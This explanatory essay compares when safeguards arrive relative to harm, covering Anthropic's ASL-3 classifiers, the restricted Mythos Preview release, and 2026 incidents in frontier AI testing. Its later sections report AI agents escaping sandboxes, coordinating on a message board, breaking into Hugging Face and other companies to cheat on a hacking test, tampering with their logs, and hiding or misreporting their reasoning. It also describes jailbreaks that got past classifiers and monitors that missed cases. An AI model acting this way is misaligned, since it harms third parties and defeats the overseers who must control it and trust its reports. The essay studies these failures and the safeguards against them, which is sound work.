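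More recent evidence is mixed. Anthropic's laboratory trial shows that even a company that allows months for a study may get the answer too late to use it. But Anthropic also held models back in 2026. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests, were not good enough for those models. Anthropic had also limited employees' use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. No written rule seems to have forced either decision.

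### Calls for a shared pace

In the summer of 2026, several companies' models broke into outside systems during tests, and by autumn the heads of the leading companies were asking for limits on everyone. In an earlier essay, Amodei had proposed that companies give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek coordination with China. On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November until at least January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and might wait longer if it was not satisfied.

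*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had put off training its most powerful models in September, but only after one of its models got around security controls and reached the internet without permission.

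Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, in addition to the dozens it had already moved. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that investors always punish restraint.

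In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. The delay is the closest Anthropic has come so far to such a pause. It shows that a company can still hold back after dropping its commitment to do so, though six weeks is short and Anthropic's other research continued.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its own model of AI progress to estimate how much the six-week delay slows AI down. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more. But the delay was meant to make one model safer and harder to steal, and the estimate doesn't measure that benefit.

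Lifland is more hopeful about waiting periods, in which a company may not use a significantly better new model to improve the next ones. Amodei wants a law that sets the wait at perhaps 60 to 90 days to begin with, and Anthropic will try 14 days voluntarily. The group's median estimates, which it regards as very uncertain, assume that the rule applies throughout the period of rapid progress:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
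|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower progress. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary, and that American companies should pause AI research as soon as possible to show they are serious. Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable.

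On the same day as Amodei, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, co-written by company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for shared safety standards. It also called for limits on how far AI's intelligence may exceed people's, and for developers to show that "sufficient safeguards are in place" before they pass each new capability threshold. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of what Amodei wants from Congress but doubts the strategy behind it, arguing that when Anthropic races to the front to set a good example, it encourages others to copy the racing as well as the example.

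OpenAI's second proposal is very close to Anthropic's 2023 promise, except that it would apply to everyone. Amodei favours a similar law, under which the government could block the training or release of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research, because it rewards those who make their models safer. A common rule would answer the argument about rivals, at least among the companies it bound, but it would not make the thresholds any clearer. Lifland, who prefers the cap, thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable while the science of measuring risk is so immature. That immaturity is partly why Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

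### The four dates

| Event | Pausing when safeguards are late |
|---|---|
| Researchers recognised the hazard | 2013 at the latest, in *Racing to the Precipice* |
| A safeguard existed | September 2023, as one company's promise to pause |
| The safeguard was in general use | not yet; Anthropic withdrew its promise in February 2026, and developers had no common rule by early December |
| First serious harm | no catastrophe of the kind Anthropic defined in 2023 is known by early December 2026 |

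## Safeguards applied before danger was confirmed: Claude in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause without ever invoking it, but it has twice restricted a model before any known case of serious harm from it. In May 2025 it added the ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without knowing whether the model was dangerous enough to need them. In April 2026, six weeks after withdrawing the promise, it offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards for a public release. These decisions are the strongest evidence from frontier AI that builders will act before danger arrives.

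### Why Anthropic acted without proof

Anthropic required its stricter ASL-3 safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its previous leading model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below this threshold not to need them. But that model had improved on tests related to biological weapons, so Anthropic decided to have the safeguards ready for its next model whether or not it needed them.

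Opus 4 then did clearly better on some of these tests, including tasks about obtaining viruses. Some outside testers said its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried before. These results did not show that a beginner could make a weapon with its help, and Anthropic was still studying that question when it released the model.

Anthropic's policy required the stricter safeguards unless the company could show that a model was well below the threshold, so uncertainty was enough to trigger them. AECL, by contrast, left the Therac-25 in use because its engineers could not reproduce the faults.

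Anthropic also wanted practice. It expected the first version of its safeguards to have flaws, and wrote that acting early let it develop and test the safeguards "before we needed them". That way, it could learn from failures while they might still be harmless.

### What ASL-3 consists of

The main protection against misuse is a set of classifiers. Anthropic described prohibited uses, related uses that might be legitimate, and clearly harmless uses. It then generated artificial examples of each and used them to train language models to tell the three apart. The classifiers read what the user types and what Claude writes, and they stop a reply that contains prohibited information. At first they covered only biological weapons.

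The safeguards are meant to defeat jailbreaks, which are requests worded to make a model ignore its restrictions. Anthropic worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work reliably on many questions. Experts had told the company that making weapons of mass destruction is long, error-prone work, so an attacker would need a model's help repeatedly. A single publicly available fact, such as the formula for the nerve agent sarin, would make little difference.

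Anthropic also pays outsiders to report universal jailbreaks and uses other programs to search past conversations for them. When Anthropic learns of one, it has a language model write many variations and trains the classifiers to block them. It aims to do this within days or weeks.

Classifiers don't help if somebody steals the model's weights, because the thief can run a copy without them. ASL-3 therefore included more than 100 security controls. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get temporary approval from a second person. Anthropic also began to limit how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the weights took up two terabytes and the limit were 20 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 100 days to copy them, which would give the security team time to notice. Anthropic's actual limits were preliminary in 2025,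 and it did not design ASL-3 to stop employees with direct access to the weights or governments that specifically target the company.

The safeguards put a bearable burden on Anthropic. The company reported that they required "moderate" extra computing, without giving a figure, and wrongly blocked some requests. It had 5.2% of its employees in security and related work, near the bottom of the 5% to 10% it had planned for. In February 2026 Anthropic described the costs to the company as reasonable.

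Before Opus 4 launched, testers found a few jailbreaks that might have worked, and Anthropic said it had found effective fixes. Much of the later evidence from outside testers is about similar classifiers that the company extended to hacking in 2026.

### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because of its uncertainty about biology, which it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, but a person who has read a correct procedure may still fail to carry it out in the laboratory, and newer models appear before laboratory trials finish.

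A nine-month trial of Opus 4 that began in May 2025 would have ended in February 2026, by which time Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. A finding that Opus 4 helped beginners would almost certainly have applied to the newer models too, but it would have come nine months late. A finding that it gave no help would have been weak evidence that Opus 4.6 gave none either. A company that waited for proof would release several models without safeguards in the meantime.

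By June 2026 Anthropic was no longer certain that blocking a narrow range of questions about biological weapons was enough. It had become concerned about well-resourced attackers, and its models had become better at practical science. In one test, they outperformed specialised programs at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, even though Anthropic had not trained them for this. The virus was a type used to deliver gene therapy, but the same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus. In response, Anthropic blocked its newest public model from answering most requests about biology and chemistry.

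Nobody has shown that Opus 4 could have helped a beginner make a weapon, so nobody knows whether ASL-3 prevented anything. The same is true of the 1970s rules on recombinant DNA.

ASL-3 also applies only to Anthropic's models. Some other companies have added similar classifiers, but in June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. It refused none of the risky biology and hacking tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of a leading closed model from December 2025. So about thirteen months after Anthropic put Opus 4 under ASL-3, anyone could probably download an equally capable model with hardly any safeguards.

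### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

The dangerous ability was much easier to demonstrate in Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to attack a computer. In an Anthropic test quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Willison observed that calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity, but he thought the caution was justified here.

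*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* attributes the model's skill at hacking to general training in coding, reasoning and working independently. The model found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, 99% of the serious flaws it had found were still unrepaired.

Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. The organisations included Apple, Amazon, Cisco, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and Nvidia. On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more, from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care.

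Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the results up to 22 May. The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, although Anthropic gave no total for how many they had repaired. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, where progress was slower:

| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Serious flaws in open-source software |
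|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated the flaw as serious | 6,202 |
| Security experts had checked it | 1,752 |
| Experts had confirmed it as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported it to the maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched it | 75 |

The 530 reports include some that maintainers had asked to receive without an expert check. Many of the reports were recent, and maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Anthropic may also have missed some patches. But several maintainers said they were badly overstretched, and some asked the company to slow down. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch.

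### Access through a vendor

The restriction seems to have failed on the first day. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that a small group from a private online forum began using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. The group used that person's login, and details from a data breach at another company helped them work out where to find the model.

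The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. A source said the group had not used the model for hacking, reportedly to avoid detection. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems. The report describes unauthorized use of the model and does not suggest that the group copied its weights. Even so, a safeguard that limits who can use a model depends on every contractor who can log in.

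### The wider release in June

On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it still had not developed them and that the hard part was making them both strong and precise. A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public.

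Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on the problem in the month before the release. Fable 5's classifiers look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model. Requests they flag go to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, and the user is told. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers broadly enough to catch many harmless requests too, and they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also keeps a record of all use for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. The same model without the hacking safeguards, called Mythos 5, went only to Glasswing partners. Its successor is still limited to vetted security specialists and life scientists, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

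Bounty hunters spent more than 1,000 hours testing Fable 5's classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. One outside tester got no harmful answers to single requests about hacking, even with 30 published jailbreak techniques. But the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short test.

Researchers at Amazon then got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June, three days after the release. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), much weaker models could produce the same code, so the bypass had not exposed any ability unique to the new model. The company trained a classifier that blocked the technique more than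 99% of the time but also blocked ordinary programming requests more often than before. It restored access on 1 July.

Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Most of the public results come from Anthropic, which had good reason to present them favorably, but the testers included two governments and a company that found a weakness. The results suggest that the classifiers make misuse much harder but not impossible, which is also what Anthropic claims.

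### How long the lead lasted

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and released its weights after two weeks of safety tests with selected security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That was about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but never past Claude's. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so the independent estimates are more useful.

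Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models for the research group Epoch AI. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores on Epoch's hacking index, some of which rest on only a few tests:

| Model | Score | Released |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 157 | March 2026 |
| GLM-5.3 (open weights) | 160 | August 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 162 | April 2026 |
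| Mythos Preview | 165 | April 2026, to selected users |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | 171 | by October 2026 |

On this index, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview but did not match it. Epoch counted back from October, but the gap between release dates would be nearer five months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also compares release dates. It found a gap of four to seven months for two earlier open-weight models, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model 93 days behind in general ability on 3 December.

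Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how many flaws open-source maintainers could repair in six and a half months. Anthropic reported 530 serious flaws and maintainers patched 75 of them, in 45 days if the work began on 7 April. Anthropic had probably started earlier, which would make the true rates lower. It expected experts to confirm that nearly 3,900 of the flaws found so far were serious.

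| Assumption | Serious flaws patched in 6.5 months | Share of 3,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers continue at the pace of the first 45 days | about 330 | 8% |
| Maintainers patch flaws as fast as Anthropic reported them | about 2,300 | 60% |

The first row is probably too pessimistic, because many maintainers had only just received their reports. The second would require them to work seven times as fast. Companies that repair their own code can patch flaws much faster. Customers of an Anthropic security tool, which used a weaker model, patched over 2,100 flaws of unstated severity in three weeks. A six-month lead is therefore useful to a firm like Mozilla, but probably too short for much of the software that volunteers maintain.

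A patch can also help attackers before it protects anyone. Open-source projects often publish a patch before users receive the update, and the patch shows where the flaw is. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned such patches into working attacks on six versions of Firefox. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and required only one click from the victim.

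Some people doubt that the lead mattered. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued in June that open-weight models were making it pointless to restrict Mythos. That undervalues the repairs that companies made in the meantime. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in the autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos Preview in April, since little had visibly changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's release. A wave of critical flaws then came to light in widely used software. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the argument but is "nervous about it", pointing out that an attacker who has found an exploit must still take other steps, such as getting people to visit a malicious website. If Lambert is right, Anthropic's caution did little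 harm but prevented less than the company hoped. If not, the lead probably ended before most of the known open-source flaws were repaired.

### Models that may never be safe to release

Anthropic could release Fable 5 because its safeguards worked well enough against outside users. Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* (Axios, 24 November) that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' most powerful unreleased models can be made public safely. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it. Some want to keep such models inside the companies, and others want to stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety.

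OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and added, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

The sources are anonymous, and the report doesn't show what share of employees agree with them. If the companies withhold these models, they will be applying a safeguard before the danger arrives, as engineers expect, at least against misuse by customers. But withholding a model doesn't prevent harm it might cause while the company trains, tests or uses it.

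### The four dates

Harm from AI hacking began before Mythos Preview. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) notes that in autumn 2025 Anthropic reported the first large spying campaign carried out almost entirely by AI. The dates for hacking therefore depend on whether they cover all AI models or only the most capable ones.

| Event | Help with biological weapons | Hacking by models like Mythos Preview |
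|---|---|---|
| Developers recognised the hazard | September 2023 at the latest, in Anthropic's first policy | autumn 2025 at the latest, with the spying campaign |
| A safeguard existed | May 2025, as ASL-3 on Opus 4 | 7 April 2026, as restricted access; 9 June 2026, as classifiers on Fable 5 |
| The safeguard was in general use | on Anthropic's leading models from May 2025; not on open-weight models | not yet; GLM-5.3's weights became public around the end of August 2026 |
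| First serious harm | none known by early December 2026 | autumn 2025 with weaker models; none known from the misuse of Mythos Preview |

Anthropic introduced safeguards against help with biological weapons before any known harm. It restricted Mythos Preview before any known serious misuse of that model, but about half a year after the first large AI-run attack. In both cases, the safeguards came first only on the models of companies that chose to install them.

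## AI models that broke into real systems during tests, 2026

A company that keeps a model from the public still has to train and test it. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during such tests. Both companies already had safeguards that would probably have stopped most of these break-ins, but had built them for public products and did not use them in the tests.

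The models were working as agents, meaning they carried out long tasks by themselves with tools such as a command line. The tests measured how well the models could hack, partly so the companies could decide how much protection each one needed before release.

### What protected OpenAI's tests

OpenAI's agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must find a flaw in a piece of software and show that an attacker could use it. They worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers). OpenAI did not intend the agents to reach the internet or one another.

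OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists the further safeguards on its public models. Classifiers block dangerous hacking requests, standing instructions tell the model to stay within its task, and a second model can review risky actions before the first one takes them. OpenAI used none of these in the hacking tests.

OpenAI had good reasons to leave out the classifiers. With them on, a low score might mean either that the model was bad at hacking or that the classifiers had blocked most of its attempts. OpenAI also needed to know what the model could do without them, in case someone stole its weights.

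That reason doesn't explain why nobody was watching the agents more closely. OpenAI already monitored many training runs and most of its internal coding agents with programs that scan a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It did not run them on these tests, even though a program that only alerts a person would not have changed the scores.

OpenAI's rules had a similar gap. The 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a model with "High" ability, but only a model at the more dangerous "Critical" level also needs them during development. The model that carried out most of the break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a safeguard required only for release would not have covered it.

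### Eight weeks of warnings

The agents' main victim was Hugging Face, a company whose website people use to share AI models and data. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble several times before the agents got there. These dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident:

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | one team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | kept running tests; the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board |
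| 27 June | a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test | on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | staff found that agents had taken control of a shared internal service | opened a security incident, took the service offline and blocked the known flaws |
| 7 July | | resumed the tests |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | asked Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
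| 19 July | a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | investigated and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | told Hugging Face that its agents might be responsible |
| 21 July | | disclosed its role publicly |

The agents reached the internet again on 8 July, one day after the tests resumed, and were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. They ran code on 41 of its servers and took credentials, some internal data and four private collections of code. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board that week. Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, investigated the incident with two METR staff members. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers'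 data.

The agents were mostly trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could not find an answer honestly looked for it elsewhere, and Hugging Face seemed a likely place to find it.

The May sighting had little effect because the team that made it and the leaders who ran the July response had different information. In June, the on-call staff judged an alert from a test in which agents were supposed to hack, so alarming activity probably looked less unusual. In July, OpenAI treated the problem mainly as a compromised piece of software, which its staff repaired without yet understanding that agents were working together to get past the restrictions. Similarly, the modifications to the Comet in early 1954 did not fix the real fault.

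OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about when staff must report such behaviour, which teams must respond and who can stop a test. It acknowledges that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

Pressure to release models may also have played a part. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go as fast as possible to keep the releases on schedule, and the employees said no extra security followed. Marcus is a longtime critic of the industry, but the newspaper's reporters had seen the messages. If the report is right, OpenAI did not apply a monitoring method it already used elsewhere, even after its own employees had recognised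 the hazard.

### Anthropic's review

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all hacking tests the same day, and had found three incidents by the next day. It described them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

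Irregular, an outside firm, had built the tests. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between the companies. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and obtained several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one that belonged to a security company. In the last, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

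The two victims Anthropic could reach by then had not noticed anything. The earliest of these incidents happened in April, the same month Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to protect other people's computers.

As at OpenAI, the models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect public versions. They still had their safety training, which teaches a model to avoid harmful behaviour, but it did not reliably stop them. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the settings of the test environment. When those settings were wrong, no other control stopped the models.

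From early April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Most teams had met their security goals by early summer. But the company wrote that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by outside firms. Its engineers had concentrated on protecting Anthropic from attackers and on the agents its employees used, and had paid less attention to the tests that brought out the most aggressive behaviour.

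In August, while gathering records for an independent investigation by METR, Anthropic found test runs that the July review had missed. In one of them, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into real systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as serious as these four.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it said they were closer to an operational failure than a model failure, since Claude seemed to believe the targets were simulated. In September it reported that its models had been reckless, and that some had explained away good evidence that they were on the real internet. The cause affects the choice of safeguards, because cutting off internet access makes the test safer but doesn't improve the model's behavior. When Anthropic recreated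 the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

The September report also estimated that the hacking classifiers on the public model Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents disclosed in July, but that a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case. The model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation misled the monitor too. OpenAI is more confident about its own monitors, calculating that the system it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved that system using what it learned from the incident, so the result doesn't show how well the system would detect something new.

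### Other companies and the second pause

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says that Meta reported similar behaviour in its internal tests, and that the UK's AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. In September *The Indian Express* reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies during tests. Four leading developers therefore had the same kind of failure within a year, so it is hard to blame the problem on one careless firm.

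*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed dozens more incidents as it searched its records. Some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in some cases agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images. All of the activity OpenAI had reported until then took place by 20 July, before its main repairs.

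On 20 September an agent in training got past the new restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI had adopted a rule in August that staff should pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false.

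OpenAI called the escape less severe than the earlier ones but stopped training its most advanced models for the second time in three months. Kahn writes that the escape suggests the August repairs were insufficient. The repairs had still helped OpenAI learn of a problem in minutes instead of weeks.

### What the companies added

OpenAI announced its first large set of repairs on 18 August, after a two-week pause in the final stage of training for models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring, a safeguard customers never see, took roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models used.

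The Hugging Face incident was only part of the reason for the August changes. OpenAI had also found that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking, at which OpenAI's policy required safeguards during development. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Astra was not involved in that attack, and OpenAI slowed work on it before anyone knew of harm from it, which is how engineers would hope an if-then commitment would work.

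| By | Company | Safeguards added |
|---|---|---|
| 25 July | OpenAI | disabled ExploitGym; stopped training and running the research model behind most of the break-in |
| 18 August | OpenAI | stronger isolation; monitoring of all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools; the 30-minute rule |
| 31 August | Anthropic | a classifier that blocks attempts to leave a test and alerts a person; stronger isolation for risky internal tests; rules for outside testers |
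| September | Anthropic | tests before release for the kinds of behaviour seen in the incidents |
| 25 September | OpenAI | new blocks against the September escape, in two independent layers |
| 23 October | OpenAI | offline environments for training and testing its most advanced models |

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (2026), describes the September blocks. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the October changes. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models once it had barred internet access.

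Anthropic paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks, and some were still awaiting human review at the end of August. It now asks outside testers to keep hacking tests off the internet by default, check internet access before every test and confirm that each task can be solved. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than statements of fact ("You do not have internet access"), because an instruction still applies if the model finds itself online and the statement is false.

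Most of these measures are ordinary security practice. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### Late safeguards or ordinary repair

An engineer could see these events as an example of learning from failure. No one is known to have died. OpenAI publicly admitted its role two days after the alert that exposed it, and Anthropic disclosed break-ins that the victims had not noticed and might never have discovered. Both companies stopped valuable work to make repairs. Investigators could also read much of what the agents had written as they worked, which was a far better record than the Comet's wreckage.

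Anthropic's earlier work on its training tasks may have prevented worse incidents. Tasks that reward a model for cheating can teach it to cheat more generally, so in April the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged over 10% of them as faulty. As an experiment, it later trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

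The case that safeguards lagged is stronger, though. At both companies, the protection that would have mattered covered public products, but the danger arose in internal use, where slow customer adoption couldn't help. OpenAI had about eight weeks between the first sighting and the shutdown, including two between the June alert and the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident and started looking only because a competitor had disclosed a similar failure.

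The limited harm also offers little reassurance, because the agents were looking for answers to a test. Agents with the same access and a more destructive aim could have done far more damage. Investigators cannot count on complete records next time, since Greenblatt and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents had tried to tamper with their logs.

At a briefing in September, Alan Chan of GovAI said that for models inside AI companies, "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He thought this was potentially a factor in some of the incidents, but didn't name one. He also doubted that the safety tests companies publish before a release represent how they use their models. His colleague Sam Manning pointed to the agents' attempts to cover their tracks, and Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the records "super, super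 unreliable".

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", which fits Rohin Shah's prediction that problems will become visible while people can still fix them. He also expected the field not to ignore the warnings. OpenAI acted on them only after its agents had attacked another company, but it then acted quickly and made real sacrifices to do so.

### The four dates

| Event | OpenAI | Anthropic |
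|---|---|---|
| Developers recognised the hazard | April 2025 at the latest, in its policy on models under development | 2025 at the latest, when it already kept most hacking tests off the internet |
| A safeguard existed | before July 2026, as sandboxes and as monitoring used on other work | 2025 at the latest, as isolated test environments |
| The safeguard was in general use | August 2026 for monitoring of tests on its more capable models; offline training environments by 23 October | 31 August 2026, when the new controls covered its internal hacking tests and its rules covered outside testers |
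| First serious harm | 11 July 2026 at the latest, at Hugging Face | January 2026, in the incident it found in August |

OpenAI's monitoring came about five weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic's new controls came at least seven months after its first known break-in.

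## When safeguards come first, and how to test this for frontier AI

OpenAI and Anthropic put proper controls on their internal tests only after their models had broken into other organisations' computers, whereas the biologists of 1974 stopped their riskiest experiments before anyone was harmed. The table below lists the four dates for each case. Some cases have two rows because the dates differ between hazards or companies.

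| Case | Hazard recognised | Safeguard existed | In general use | First serious harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet cabin fatigue | mid-1952 | June 1954 | July 1956 | January 1954 | lagged by 2½ years |
| Therac-25 | by the 1970s | by the 1970s | about August 1987 | June 1985 | lagged by about 2 years |
| Memory errors | 1972 | 1972 | about 2008, partial defences only | November 1988 | lagged by about 20 years |
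| Year 2000 bug | 1960 | 1960 | late 1999 | January 2000 | led by a few months at most |
| Quantum attacks on encryption | 1994 | 2022 | about half of web traffic by late 2025; signatures not yet | none known | ahead so far on the web |
| Recombinant DNA | June 1971 | July 1974 | July 1974 | none documented | led |
| Pausing AI when safeguards are late | 2013 | September 2023 | not yet | none known | undecided |
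| AI help with biological weapons | September 2023 | May 2025 | at some developers only | none known | ahead so far at those developers |
| AI hacking | autumn 2025 | April 2026 | not yet | autumn 2025 | lagged |
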